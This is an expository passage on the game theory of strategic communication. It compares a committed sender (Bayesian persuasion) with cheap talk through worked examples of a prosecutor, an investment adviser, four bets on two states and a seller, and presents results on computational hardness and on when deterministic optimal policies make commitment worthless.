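The dependence on A* also explains why we can't add the interim constraint to the linear program. In a linear program, the average of two feasible outcomes is always feasible. Suppose the prior probability of guilt is exactly 0.5, so that the judge is indifferent between her two actions when she has no information. It is an equilibrium for the prosecutor always to recommend conviction and for the judge to obey, and the same is true of acquittal. The average of these two outcomes, in which the prosecutor tosses a coin between the two recommendations, is obedient,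 but it violates the interim constraint because he would always recommend conviction instead. If we fix A* in advance, the problem becomes linear again, because the constraint sets x(ω, a) to zero wherever the sender prefers another action in A*.

A sender who is indifferent between actions a and b in some state is willing to randomize between them, but the result is usually inefficient. The receiver usually prefers one of the two actions, and always taking it in that state would make her better off without hurting him. Arieli and colleagues conclude that for generic payoffs, a cheap-talk outcome can be Pareto efficient, meaning that no feasible outcome would help one player without hurting the other, only if it is deterministic. The improved outcome need not be an equilibrium, however, because changing what the sender recommends in one state also changes the receiver's posteriors.

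### A policy that is best on average but not in every state

If the investor in the investment example lost 3 instead of 1 when she invested in M, the adviser would still want her to invest in G and M, since his payoffs are unchanged. But if he recommended investing in both, her expected payoff from obeying would be 0.3 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.3, so she would ignore him.

With commitment, he can solve this problem by recommending investment less often in M. Let g, m and b be the probabilities that he recommends investing and the state is G, M or B respectively. He wants to maximize g + m − b, and the investor obeys "invest" if

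2g − 3m − 2b ≥ 0.

Recommending investment in state B hurts the adviser and makes the investor less willing to obey, so b = 0. Recommending it in state G benefits him and makes her more willing to obey, so g takes its highest possible value, 0.3. The inequality then becomes m ≤ 0.2, and the adviser sets m = 0.2. Since state M has probability 0.3, he recommends investing in that state 2/3 of the time and waiting 1/3 of the time. The investor strictly prefers to obey "wait", because investing would lose her money in both M and B. The adviser's persuasion payoff is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

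This policy satisfies the interim constraint in G and B but violates it in M:

| | G | M | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the policy recommends investing | always | 2/3 of the time | never |
| Adviser's expected payoff | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| His payoff from always saying "invest" if the investor obeys | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In M, the policy requires the sender to say "wait" 1/3 of the time, even though he would rather say "invest". If he always said "invest" in M and the investor still obeyed, his overall payoff would rise from 0.5 to 0.6. But she would then expect to lose 0.3 by following his advice, so she would stop following it.

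The committed adviser's policy is optimal on average, but only among policies the investor would obey, so there can still be a state in which he would want to depart from it. When he compares policies under commitment, he takes into account that the investor will respond differently to a different policy. If he announced that he would always say "invest" in M, she would stop investing in G too, so he says "wait" some of the time in M to make her willing to follow his advice. Without commitment, he takes her responses as given. His expected payoff is then a sum of separate terms, one for each state, and he can raise the term for M without lowering the others. His best response must therefore be optimal in every state that can occur, as Sobel states for signaling games in general.

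The sender's cheap-talk payoff is 0. Babichenko and colleagues' result for two actions implies that the best equilibrium is either babbling or one in which the investor obeys advice to invest in states G and M. She won't obey that advice, so the best equilibrium is babbling, in which she waits.

We can also see this directly. In G and M, the adviser sends only the messages that give him the highest chance of an investment. He may also send them some of the time in B. Investing after every one of these messages would lose the investor money on average, so she is sure to wait after at least one of them. Since they all give the same chance of an investment, that chance must be zero.

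Farrell's test doesn't help the adviser here. He wants the investor to believe "the state is G" when it is M as well as when it is G, so the claim isn't credible. If he says "the state is G or M", she will wait even if she believes him.

The adviser and the investor are both worse off because he can't commit. If he could commit to telling the truth, she would invest only in G, which would give him 0.3 and her 0.6. Under cheap talk they both get 0. Unlike the prosecutor, the adviser is willing to warn the investor about the bad state, so truth-telling fails only because he would also say "invest" in M.

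Let c be the investor's loss in M. She obeys advice to invest in both G and M if 0.6 − 0.3c ≥ 0, that is, if c is at most 2. Cheap talk breaks down suddenly when c exceeds 2. At these larger losses, a committed adviser in M recommends investing a fraction 2/c of the time, and his payoff is 0.3 + 0.6/c.

| Investor's loss in M | How often a committed adviser recommends investing in M | Persuasion payoff | Cheap-talk payoff |
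|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2.1 | 95% | 0.59 | 0 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 6 | 33% | 0.40 | 0 |

When the loss c rises from 2 to 2.1, a committed adviser has to hold back in only about one in twenty cases of M, and his payoff hardly changes. Without commitment he can't credibly hold back at all, so he loses the investor's trust in G as well. The value of commitment jumps from 0 to 0.59, then falls as c rises further, because a committed adviser gains less when the loss in M is larger.

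## Equilibria in which the receiver randomizes, and the cost of finding the best one

Checking each set of recommendations finds the sender's best equilibrium among those in which the receiver takes a single action after each message. If the receiver has only two actions, no equilibrium in which the receiver randomizes is better for the sender. With more actions, the sender can sometimes do better if the receiver randomizes, and this search misses those equilibria.

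### Four bets on two states

Babichenko and colleagues give an example with two equally likely states, 0 and 1, and four actions. We can think of the actions as bets on the state:

| | a₁: bold bet on 0 | a₂: cautious bet on 0 | a₃: cautious bet on 1 | a₄: bold bet on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's payoff in state 0 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| Sender's payoff in state 1 | 3 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| Receiver's payoff in state 0 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −5 |
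| Receiver's payoff in state 1 | −5 | −2 | 2 | 3 |

Both players gain from a cautious bet on the right state. But a receiver who knows the state would rather bet boldly, and the sender loses 1 when a bold bet is correct.

Let q be the receiver's posterior probability that the state is 1. Her expected payoffs from a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄ are 3 − 8q, 2 − 4q, −2 + 4q and −5 + 8q. She therefore takes a₁ when q is below 1/4, a₂ between 1/4 and 1/2, a₃ between 1/2 and 3/4, and a₄ above 3/4. At each boundary she is indifferent between the two neighbouring actions.

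A committed sender recommends the cautious bet on the true state with probability 3/4 and on the other state with probability 1/4. The receiver's posterior is then 1/4 after "take a₂" and 3/4 after "take a₃". At both posteriors she is indifferent between the cautious bet and the bold one, and by convention she follows the recommendation. The sender gets 2 with probability 3/4 and −2 with probability 1/4, for an expected payoff of 1. He can't do better, because no action that is optimal for the receiver at any posterior gives him an expected payoff above 1.

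The deliberate errors keep the receiver cautious, but without commitment the sender wouldn't make them. In state 0, a₂ gives him 2 and a₃ gives him −2, so he would always say "take a₂". In state 1, he would always say "take a₃". His message would then reveal the state, and she would bet boldly.

### Pure recommendations leave the sender with nothing

Could some other set of recommendations work? The sender has no ties between actions in either state, so when the receiver is obedient he always recommends his favourite among the actions in use. With two states, he uses at most two recommendations. There are six pairs to check:

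| Available recommendations | Sender's choice in state 0 | Sender's choice in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂ | a₂ | a₁ |
| a₁, a₃ | a₁ | a₁ |
| a₁, a₄ | a₄ | a₁ |
| a₂, a₃ | a₂ | a₃ |
| a₂, a₄ | a₄ | a₄ |
| a₃, a₄ | a₄ | a₃ |

When the sender chooses between recommending a₁ and a₃, or between a₂ and a₄, he recommends the same action in both states, so he uses only one of the two. With any other pair, his recommendation reveals the state. A receiver who knows the state takes a₁ in state 0 and a₄ in state 1, but no pair leads the sender to recommend those actions in those states.

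This leaves the equilibria with a single recommendation, which gives the receiver no information. At the prior of 1/2 she is willing to take a₂ or a₃ but not a₁ or a₄. Both a₂ and a₃ give the sender 2 in one state and −2 in the other, so his expected payoff is 0.

### The receiver tosses a coin

Now suppose the sender uses two messages, "low" and "high", and mixes them as a committed sender would mix his recommendations. He says "low" 3/4 of the time in state 0 and 1/4 of the time in state 1. The receiver's posterior is 1/4 after "low" and 3/4 after "high". She tosses a fair coin to choose between a₁ and a₂ after "low", and between a₃ and a₄ after "high", instead of always betting cautiously.

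She is willing to do this because she is indifferent between the two actions at each posterior. The coin also makes the sender indifferent between his messages:

| | Sender's expected payoff from "low" | Sender's expected payoff from "high" |
|---|---|---|
| State 0 | (−1 + 2)/2 = 1/2 | (−2 + 3)/2 = 1/2 |
| State 1 | (3 − 2)/2 = 1/2 | (2 − 1)/2 = 1/2 |

The sender gets 1/2 whatever he says, so he is willing to mix the messages in the required proportions. This is a cheap-talk equilibrium, and it improves on the best equilibrium in pure recommendations, which gives him 0.

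Babichenko and colleagues verify by exhaustive search that no equilibrium gives the sender more than 1/2, but we can also show this by hand. Suppose the sender sent some message only in state 0. The receiver would respond with a₁, which gives the sender 3 in state 1, more than any other action. In state 1 he would therefore send only messages that made her take a₁ for certain. She would then take a₁ after every message, which requires every posterior to be at most 1/4. This is impossible because the posteriors must average to 1/2. By symmetry, he can't send a message only in state 1 either.

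He therefore sends every message in both states and must be indifferent among them in both. If the messages carry any information, some leave q below 1/2 and others leave it above. Let t be the probability that the receiver takes a₁ rather than a₂ after a message of the first kind, and s the probability that she takes a₄ rather than a₃ after the other kind. The sender is indifferent in state 0 if

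2 − 3t = 5s − 2,

and in state 1 if

5t − 2 = 2 − 3s.

The only solution is t = s = 1/2. Every informative equilibrium therefore gives the sender 1/2, and every uninformative one gives him 0.

If the payoffs changed slightly, a similar equilibrium would still exist, because small changes in the posteriors and the coin's probabilities would make the sender indifferent again. A sender who randomizes between two pure recommendations is indifferent only if both happen to give the same payoff, since there are no coin probabilities to adjust.

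### What the coin costs

| Outcome | Sender's payoff | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious bet on the true state, every time | 2 | 2 |
| Best policy with commitment | 1 | 1 |
| Cheap talk with the coin | 1/2 | 1 |
| Cheap talk with pure recommendations | 0 | 0 |

The receiver does as well in the equilibrium with the coin as when the sender can commit. The sender loses 1/2, the value of commitment here, because half of her bets are bold. If she always bet cautiously after the same messages, her payoff would stay at 1 and his would rise to 1, but he would no longer be willing to send both messages in both states.

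Arieli and colleagues show that this kind of waste is typical when the receiver randomizes, because both players are indifferent between the same actions only for exceptional payoffs.

Both players would get 2 if the receiver made a cautious bet on the true state every time. Neither cheap talk nor commitment can achieve this, because a receiver who can infer the state bets boldly, and commitment solves only the sender's incentive problem.

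### Why the sender can't toss the coin for her

With commitment, the sender could always randomize on the receiver's behalf. Suppose he tries this here. When he would have said "low", he tosses a coin and says either "take a₁" or "take a₂". When he would have said "high", he says either "take a₃" or "take a₄". If he follows this rule, each action occurs as often in each state as before. The receiver is willing to obey because her posterior is still 1/4 when he recommends a₁ or a₂, and 3/4 when he recommends a₃ or a₄.

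But the sender no longer follows the rule, because in state 0 he can say "take a₄" every time and get 3. In the original equilibrium, the receiver tossed the coin after the sender had spoken, so the sender couldn't get a₄ without an equal chance of a₃. He only had to be indifferent between two lotteries, each worth 1/2. Now he would have to be indifferent between the four actions themselves, which are worth −1, 2, −2 and 3 to him.

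When the receiver can randomize, the sender's constraint is therefore about lotteries:

if π(m | ω) > 0, then Σ ρ(a | m) v(a, ω) ≥ Σ ρ(a | m′) v(a, ω) for every m′ in use,

where both sums run over actions. The interim constraint on pure recommendations is the special case in which each lottery puts all its weight on one action.

We can still give messages a standard form if each one names a lottery, such as "toss a coin between a₁ and a₂". Wolitzky proves this by renaming each message after the receiver's response to it. The sender can then induce the same set of lotteries as before, or a smaller one, so he has no new reason to deviate. But with at least two actions there are infinitely many lotteries, so we can no longer check every set of recommendations one by one.

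### One message per state is enough

Babichenko and colleagues show that any payoff the sender can get in a cheap-talk equilibrium is also available in an equilibrium that uses no more messages than there are states, even if infinitely many messages are possible. Kamenica and Lin credit this bound to a 1990 paper by Steven Matthews.

The proof uses Carathéodory's theorem. With n states, a posterior has n − 1 free coordinates, because its probabilities add up to 1. The theorem therefore implies that if the prior is a weighted average of many posteriors, it is also a weighted average of at most n of them. We can drop the messages that lead to the other posteriors and adjust how often the sender uses the rest.

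The result is still an equilibrium. Each remaining message leads to the same posterior as before, so the receiver's old response is still optimal. In each state the sender uses only messages he was already willing to send in that state, and he has fewer alternatives. He was indifferent among those messages, so his payoff doesn't change.

The receiver's payoff can change, because she may be better off after some messages than after others. To preserve her payoff, we need to keep one more number fixed, and the same argument then gives a bound of n + 1 messages.

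For persuasion, the number of actions is also an upper bound on the number of messages needed. But the proof relies on merging messages, which can break a cheap-talk equilibrium when the receiver randomizes.

### Why the linear program no longer works

Letting the receiver randomize doesn't make the set of equilibria convex, so a single linear program still can't describe it. In the four-action example, the sender can get 0 or 1/2 in equilibrium but nothing in between.

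The problem becomes easy if we know in advance which messages the sender uses in each state and which actions the receiver may take after each message. The receiver's conditions are then linear in π, and the sender's are linear in ρ. The sender's payoff in each state is the value to him of any message he uses there, so it is also linear in ρ. A computer can check that a suitable π exists and separately find the best ρ.

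The number of patterns to try makes the search hard. With ten states and ten messages, there are 100 state-message pairs, and for each pair the sender either uses the message in that state or doesn't. This gives 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, more than 10³⁰, without counting the receiver's choices.

Babichenko and colleagues trace the difficulty to two features of cheap talk. The sender sends only messages that are optimal for him in the current state, and he compares them only with other messages in use. They note that linear programming could be adapted to handle either feature alone.

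We could require the receiver to follow every recommendation, including those the sender never makes in equilibrium. The sender would then have to recommend his favourite of *all* actions in every state, which is a linear condition. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (Zhang and Li, 2026) imposes this condition in the case without commitment and points out that it captures only some cheap-talk equilibria. In the four-action example it captures none, not even babbling, because the sender would have to recommend a₄ in state 0 and a₁ in state 1, and the receiver would ignore him.

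### How hard the problem is

A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. An algorithm is fast if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem.

Babichenko and colleagues prove that finding the sender's best cheap-talk equilibrium is NP-hard. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, even finding an equilibrium that gives him within 1/113,792 of his best equilibrium payoff is NP-hard. It is also NP-hard to tell whether any equilibrium gives the sender more than babbling does, or whether any gives the receiver more. A simple general formula for the sender's best cheap-talk payoff is therefore unlikely to exist, since evaluating it would solve NP-hard problems.

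The constant is less than 0.00001, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that always gets within, say, 0.01 of the best payoff. Babichenko and colleagues didn't try to find the largest constant for which the result holds.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a cheap-talk game. The puzzle has variables that can be true or false, and clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". An assignment contradicts this clause only if x₁ and x₂ are false and x₃ is true. The aim is to assign values to as many variables as possible without contradicting any clause. Each variable appears in exactly four clauses.

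For each clause, the game has seven equally likely states. One stands for the clause itself. The other six stand for its three variables and their negations. The receiver's payoffs pick out certain groups of states. If a message tells her that the state is in one of these groups, with all members equally likely, she takes a special action that suits the group. At any other posterior, she takes an action that gives the sender −7. The groups are as follows:

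- All four states that stand for a variable, or all four that stand for its negation. The sender gets 1 in each of these states.
- A clause's own state together with one state for each of its variables, in a combination that satisfies the clause. The sender gets 0.
- Any single state that stands for a variable or its negation. The sender gets 0.

He also gets −7 if he sends a group's message in a state outside the group.

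The sender wants to form as many of the groups worth 1 as he can. But the clause states have no group of their own, so each needs three partners that he hasn't already put in a group worth 1. If he groups the four states for x₁, only the states for "not x₁" are left as partners, which amounts to setting x₁ to false. Suppose he sets x₁ and x₂ to false and x₃ to true. The remaining partners for the clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" then form the one combination that doesn't satisfy it, and he gets −7 in the clause's state. He would do better to break up one of the groups, losing 1 in each of four states but avoiding the loss of 7.

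If the puzzle has m clauses and its solution assigns k variables, the sender's best payoff is 4k/7m. Anyone who could find his best equilibrium could therefore solve the puzzle. It is NP-hard even to distinguish puzzles where k is at least 3047.6/3048 of all variables from those where k is below 3047.1/3048. The constant in the theorem is so small because this gap is narrow.

The same game is easy to solve with commitment. A committed sender could split a state for x₁ between the group worth 1 and a clause's group in any proportion, and a linear program finds the best proportions. Without commitment, the sender always sends a message worth 1 if one is available in that state, so his choices become all or nothing, like the truth values in the puzzle.

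Finding the sender's best equilibrium in these games is just as hard when we allow only pure recommendations, because in the best equilibrium that Babichenko and colleagues construct, the receiver takes one action for certain after each message. With four actions we had at most 15 sets of recommendations to check, but with 30 actions there are over a billion.

### Cases with fast algorithms

The hard games have many states and many actions, and the sender's payoff depends on the state. Fast algorithms exist for several narrower classes of games:

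| Class of games | Best policy with commitment | Best cheap-talk equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of states and actions | fast | NP-hard |
| Fixed number of states | fast | fast |
| Two actions | fast | fast |
| Sender's payoff depends only on the action | fast | fast |
| Fixed number of actions, three or more | fast | apparently open |

With n states, the sender needs at most n messages. He has nⁿ pure strategies, each assigning one message to every state, and the receiver has |A|ⁿ, each assigning one of the |A| actions to every message. Babichenko and colleagues search through the ways the players could mix these strategies. For a fixed n, the search takes time polynomial in the number of actions, but that time grows very quickly with n. For example, the sender has four pure strategies when there are two states and ten billion when there are ten.

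With two actions, the best equilibrium can be found in time proportional to the number of states. Each lottery over actions is described by one number, the probability of the first action. In every state where the sender prefers that action, he sends the message that makes it most likely. With three actions, a lottery takes two numbers to describe, and the sender may rank the same lotteries in many different ways depending on the state.

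If the sender cares only about the receiver's action, like a think tank that wants a politician to adopt a particular policy, Vohra and colleagues give a simple procedure. It adds actions one at a time, from the sender's favourite to his least favourite. At each step, a linear program finds the highest probability with which a *committed* sender could get the receiver to take one of the actions added so far. The procedure stops when this probability reaches 1, and the sender's cheap-talk payoff is his payoff from the last action added.

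In the courtroom example with a prior of 0.3, the procedure starts with conviction. A committed prosecutor can get a conviction with probability at most 0.6, so the procedure adds acquittal. The probability of getting either a conviction or an acquittal is 1, so the cheap-talk payoff is the value of an acquittal, which is 0.

A game with two actions can become computationally hard again if the sender can commit to payments that depend on the state and the receiver's action, such as a refund if a product turns out to be defective. Geffner studies this setting, where choosing the best payment scheme is NP-hard. A small change in a payment can switch the sender's preferred recommendation in some state, which abruptly changes whether the receiver should trust him.

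The difficulty disappears if the sender can publicly commit to a lottery over payment schemes and privately learn which one applies before he speaks. With two actions, the best lottery needs at most two schemes, which differ in only one state, and a computer can find this lottery quickly. The sender can then switch his recommendation in that state some of the time, instead of always or never.

Babichenko and colleagues left open whether a fast algorithm exists for any fixed number of actions above two, even for three. The question still appears to be open. Geffner, writing in October 2026, cites only their result for two actions.

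Pure recommendations are easy to handle when the number of actions is fixed, because the number of sets to check is then fixed too. How to find equilibria in which the receiver randomizes remains unsolved. These equilibria matter for the size of the cheap-talk payoff, but usually not for whether it equals the persuasion payoff, because Kamenica and Lin show that for generic payoffs the receiver never randomizes on path when the sender gets his persuasion payoff.

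## Why deterministic optimal policies need no commitment

Finding the sender's cheap-talk payoff is NP-hard, but checking whether it equals his persuasion payoff is usually easy. Kamenica and Lin prove that with finitely many states and actions and generic payoffs, commitment has no value if and only if some optimal policy is deterministic, meaning that it makes a single recommendation in each state. We can therefore solve the committed sender's linear program and check whether the solution is deterministic, without finding any cheap-talk equilibria. One solution is enough because, as Arieli and colleagues note, the program has only one optimal outcome for generic payoffs.

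The prosecutor fits this pattern. He benefits from commitment when the prior is 0.3 and his optimal policy is random, but not when the prior is 0.7 and his optimal policy is deterministic.

### From an optimal policy to an equilibrium

Under a deterministic policy, the receiver learns from a message only that the state is one of those in which the sender sends it. Ten states have 1,023 nonempty subsets, so deterministic policies can produce at most 1,023 posteriors. The receiver is indifferent between two given actions at a given posterior only if her payoffs satisfy a particular linear equation. The set of payoffs that satisfy it has measure zero, and so does the union of these sets over all posteriors and pairs of actions. For generic payoffs, then, a receiver who obeys a deterministic policy strictly prefers to do so, and every obedience inequality has slack.

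Now suppose that an optimal policy is deterministic but violates the interim incentive constraint. In some state ω the sender recommends a, although he would rather have b, which he recommends in another state. A committed sender could change the policy slightly, moving a small probability ε in state ω from a to b. If the receiver still obeyed, his payoff would rise by

ε [v(b, ω) − v(a, ω)] > 0.

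The change alters each obedience inequality by at most ε times the largest difference between two of the receiver's payoffs in state ω. Since all the inequalities had slack, the receiver still obeys when ε is small enough. The new policy would then give the sender a higher payoff than the optimal policy, which is impossible. The original policy must therefore satisfy the interim constraint, and because the receiver also obeys it, the policy is a cheap-talk equilibrium.

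The prosecutor's full-disclosure policy illustrates the argument. With a prior of 0.3, the judge convicts exactly the guilty and strictly prefers to follow both recommendations. When the defendant is innocent, the prosecutor would rather recommend conviction, and commitment lets him do so some of the time. If he recommends conviction for innocent defendants who make up 1% of the total, the conviction rate rises from 30% to 31%. The judge still obeys because 30 of every 31 defendants he recommends convicting are guilty. Full disclosure is therefore not optimal.

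Under the prosecutor's optimal policy, by contrast, the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting when told to convict. The prosecutor would still like to lie about the remaining innocent defendants, but he can't profit by adding these lies to his policy, because the judge would then stop convicting. In general, the sender can be tempted to lie under an optimal policy only if an obedience constraint binds, meaning that the receiver is indifferent between following a recommendation and taking another action. For generic payoffs, this never happens under a deterministic policy.

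The deterministic policy has to be optimal among all policies, including random ones, because banning randomization doesn't by itself make commitment worthless. Kamenica and Lin consider a prosecutor who can commit but must, by law, use a deterministic policy. He would choose full disclosure and convict 30% of defendants, compared with 0% under cheap talk.

### Why the receiver doesn't randomize

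For the converse, suppose some cheap-talk equilibrium gives the sender his persuasion payoff. Either player might randomize in it, so we have to show that a deterministic policy would give the sender just as much. Kamenica and Lin deal with the receiver's randomization first.

Suppose the receiver randomizes between two actions after some message. She must be indifferent between them at her posterior. The sender must also be indifferent between them on average at that posterior. Otherwise she could always take the action he prefers, which would still be a best response for her, and he would get more than his persuasion payoff.

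With two states, both players are indifferent at the same posterior only by coincidence, which generic payoffs rule out. With three states it can happen without any coincidence, but then a committed sender could do better. Suppose the receiver can accept or reject a proposal, rejecting pays both players 0, and some message leaves her with the following posterior:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
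|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Sender's payoff if she accepts | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Receiver's payoff if she accepts | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Accepting gives each player 0 on average, so both are indifferent. But the sender could replace this message with two others, each used half the time. After the first, states 1 and 3 are equally likely, and after the second, states 2 and 3 are equally likely. The receiver is still indifferent after either message, so she can accept after the first, which gives the sender (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and reject after the second, when accepting would give him −1. His average payoff rises from 0 to 1/2, so the original policy wasn't optimal.

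The general proof uses the same idea. A posterior over n states has n − 1 free coordinates, and for generic payoffs each tie between actions removes one. If the posterior satisfies both players' ties, dropping the sender's ties frees at least one coordinate. He can then move the posterior in two opposite directions while keeping the receiver indifferent, and she can take whichever action he now prefers. (If the posterior rules out some states, the same argument applies to the remaining ones.) So when the sender gets his persuasion payoff, the receiver takes a single action after each message he uses.

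### Why the sender needn't randomize either

The sender's randomization is easier to remove. With generic payoffs, he is never indifferent between two actions when he knows the state. Any two messages he sends in the same state must therefore lead to the same action, so he can replace them with one recommendation. The resulting equilibrium has the same outcome, and he always makes the same recommendation in a given state. A committed sender could announce this strategy as his policy, so some optimal policy is deterministic.

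Both steps are needed because an equilibrium can involve randomization even when the sender has no ties between actions. In the game with four bets on two states, the receiver's coin toss made the sender indifferent between messages but left him with only half of his persuasion payoff. The first step shows that, for generic payoffs, a coin toss that makes him indifferent in this way always leaves him with less than his persuasion payoff.

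### When randomization helps in cheap talk

Unlike the first theorem, Kamenica and Lin's second theorem starts from a sender who has no commitment. For generic payoffs, he would gain from commitment if he does strictly better in some cheap-talk equilibrium than in any equilibrium where his own strategy is deterministic. If commitment had no value, the two steps above would turn his best equilibrium into an equally good one where his strategy is deterministic.

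In the game with four bets, the sender gets 0 in the best deterministic equilibrium and 1/2 in the best equilibrium overall. We can infer from these two payoffs that commitment is valuable, without calculating his persuasion payoff of 1.

The converse of the second theorem is false. With a prior of 0.3, the prosecutor gets no convictions from cheap talk whether or not he randomizes, so randomizing does not help him, but commitment would raise his payoff by 0.6.

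Together, the two theorems imply that for generic payoffs, a sender who benefits from randomizing in cheap talk would also benefit from randomizing if he could commit. The reverse need not hold, since the prosecutor benefits from randomizing only when he can commit.

### Slack matters more than determinism

The perturbation argument uses determinism only to show that the receiver isn't indifferent, so it also works for any optimal policy that gives her a single best action after every message. If such a policy exists, commitment has no value.

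If there is no such policy, every optimal policy leaves the receiver indifferent after some message. With generic payoffs, deterministic policies don't create indifference, so no optimal policy is deterministic and, by the converse just proved, commitment is valuable. This proves the link between commitment and receiver indifference mentioned earlier. For generic payoffs, commitment is valuable exactly when the sender can't reach his persuasion payoff without leaving the receiver indifferent after some message.

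### Two kinds of exception

The theorem can fail in either direction when payoffs are exceptional. One of Kamenica and Lin's examples has the same structure as the following sale. A product works with probability 1/2, and the seller earns 1 if it sells. The price equals the value of a working product to the buyer, so she gains nothing from buying a working one and loses 1 from buying a broken one. She is therefore willing to buy only if she is certain that the product works, and even then she is indifferent.

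The seller's optimal policy is full disclosure, which is deterministic and gives him a payoff of 1/2. Without commitment, he would say that every product works, and the buyer would never buy. Commitment therefore raises his payoff from 0 to 1/2, even though he doesn't need to randomize. The proof fails here because the obedience constraint has no slack. If he recommended even a tiny fraction of the broken products, the buyer would stop buying.

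The opposite exception is a game in which the sender needs to randomize but doesn't need commitment. Kamenica and Lin give one with two equally likely states and three actions:

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's payoff in state 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Sender's payoff in state 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Receiver's payoff in state 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Receiver's payoff in state 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The receiver takes a₁ if her posterior probability of state 2 is below 1/3, a₂ if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and a₃ if it is above 2/3. Full disclosure and no information each give the sender an expected payoff of 1/2. He gets 1 if he always says "low" in state 1 and says "low" or "high" with equal probability in state 2. The receiver's posterior is then 1/3 after "low" and 1 after "high". No policy gives him more, because at every posterior, any action that is optimal for the receiver gives him an expected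 payoff of at most 1.

After "low" the receiver is indifferent between a₁ and a₂, and so is the sender on average. The receiver can therefore choose between them with a fair coin without lowering the sender's expected payoff. In state 2, "low" now gives him (3 − 1)/2 = 1, the same as "high", so he is willing to randomize. In state 1, "low" gives him (0 + 2)/2 = 1 and "high" gives him −2, so he sends "low". He therefore gets his persuasion payoff in a cheap-talk equilibrium.

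This works because both players happen to be indifferent at a posterior of 1/3. In the game with four bets, only the receiver was indifferent at the posterior where she randomized, so her randomizing lowered the sender's payoff.

### Lipnowski's result for continuous value functions

The three-action game is a case of a more general result. Let V(μ) be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver has posterior μ and breaks ties in the sender's favour. In most games, V jumps when the receiver switches actions. In the courtroom, for example, it jumps from 0 to 1 when the probability of guilt reaches 0.5. In the three-action game, V has no jumps. As the probability of state 2 rises from 0 to 1, V rises to 1, falls to 0 and rises to 1 again, and at each belief where the receiver switches, both actions give the sender the same expected payoff.

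In a 2020 working paper, Elliot Lipnowski proved Françoise Forges's conjecture that cheap talk gives the sender the same payoff as committed persuasion if V is continuous and there are finitely many states and actions. Kamenica and Lin point out that V is continuous only for a measure-zero set of payoffs, so the result doesn't conflict with their theorem.

Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, gives a more general proof that also covers contracts and other problems in which one party can commit. Applied to communication, it runs as follows:

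- Take an optimal policy, and suppose that the sender's best payoff doesn't jump when he changes the policy slightly. Then, for every policy close enough to the original, the receiver has a best response that would still give him his persuasion payoff if he used the original policy.
- Look for a nearby policy and a response of this kind such that the response is best for the receiver given the policy, and no other nearby policy is better for the sender given the response. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that equilibria exist, guarantees that there is such a pair.
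- The sender gets at least his persuasion payoff from this pair, because he could have chosen the original policy. He can't get more, because the receiver is playing a best response.
- For a fixed response, his payoff is linear in his policy. If no nearby policy is better, no policy anywhere is better. The pair is therefore a cheap-talk equilibrium.

The proof shows that the right coin exists without saying what it is. In the three-action game we could find it by hand.

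Hancart's argument needs continuity only near the optimal policy, so it also covers the case in which the receiver strictly prefers her action after every message, as she does at a deterministic optimum with generic payoffs. A slight change to the policy then doesn't change her actions, so the sender's payoff changes only slightly. In Lipnowski's case, her actions may change, but the sender doesn't mind.

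### The two gains can differ greatly in size

Commitment is valuable exactly when randomization is, but the gain from one can be large while the gain from the other is small. Kamenica and Lin show this by slightly changing the payoffs in their two exceptional games.

Suppose first that the seller cuts his price a little, so the buyer gains 0.01 from a working product and he still earns about 1 per sale. She now buys if the probability that the product works is at least 1/1.01, or about 99%. A committed seller recommends every working product and 1% of the broken ones, so he makes a sale with probability 0.505. He would disclose everything and get 0.5 if he couldn't randomize, and he would get nothing if he couldn't commit.

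In the three-action game, suppose the sender's payoff from a₂ in state 1 is 2.03 instead of 2. The receiver's payoffs are unchanged, so the coin toss still works. The cheap-talk equilibrium now gives the sender 1.0075, just below his persuasion payoff. The best deterministic policy gives him about half as much.

| | Best deterministic policy | Persuasion payoff | Gain from randomization | Gain from commitment |
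|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale with a slightly lower price | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.005 | 0.505 |
| Three actions with a slightly changed payoff | 0.515 | 1.015 | 0.5 | at most 0.0075 |

Commitment is worth about 100 times as much as randomization in the sale, but at most 1/66 as much in the other game. Kamenica and Lin prove that the gain from either can be arbitrarily large while the gain from the other is arbitrarily small, and that this happens for sets of payoffs with positive measure. We therefore can't infer anything from an almost deterministic policy about how much the sender would lose without commitment.

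### How often commitment is dispensable

The theorem would matter less if optimal policies were almost never deterministic. To find out how often they are, Kamenica and Lin look at the simplest thing a sender could do, which is to ask for his favourite action in every state. For each action a, let Ω(a) be the set of states in which the sender likes a best among all actions. A receiver who hears him ask for a learns that the state is in Ω(a). She is willing to comply if

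Σ p(ω) [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0 for every other action b,

where the sum runs over the states in Ω(a). Kamenica and Lin call a game *felicitous* if this holds for every action. In a felicitous game the sender gets his favourite action in every state, so he has no reason to lie and nothing to gain from commitment. The adviser whom the investor could believe was in this position.

Now fix the sender's payoffs and draw each of the receiver's payoffs independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If she knows only that the state is in Ω(a), each of the |A| actions is equally likely to be her best choice, so she complies with probability 1/|A|. The sets Ω(a) don't overlap, which makes her compliance with one request independent of her compliance with another. If every action is the sender's favourite in some state, she complies with all the requests with probability

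(1/|A|) × (1/|A|) × … × (1/|A|) = 1/|A|^|A|.

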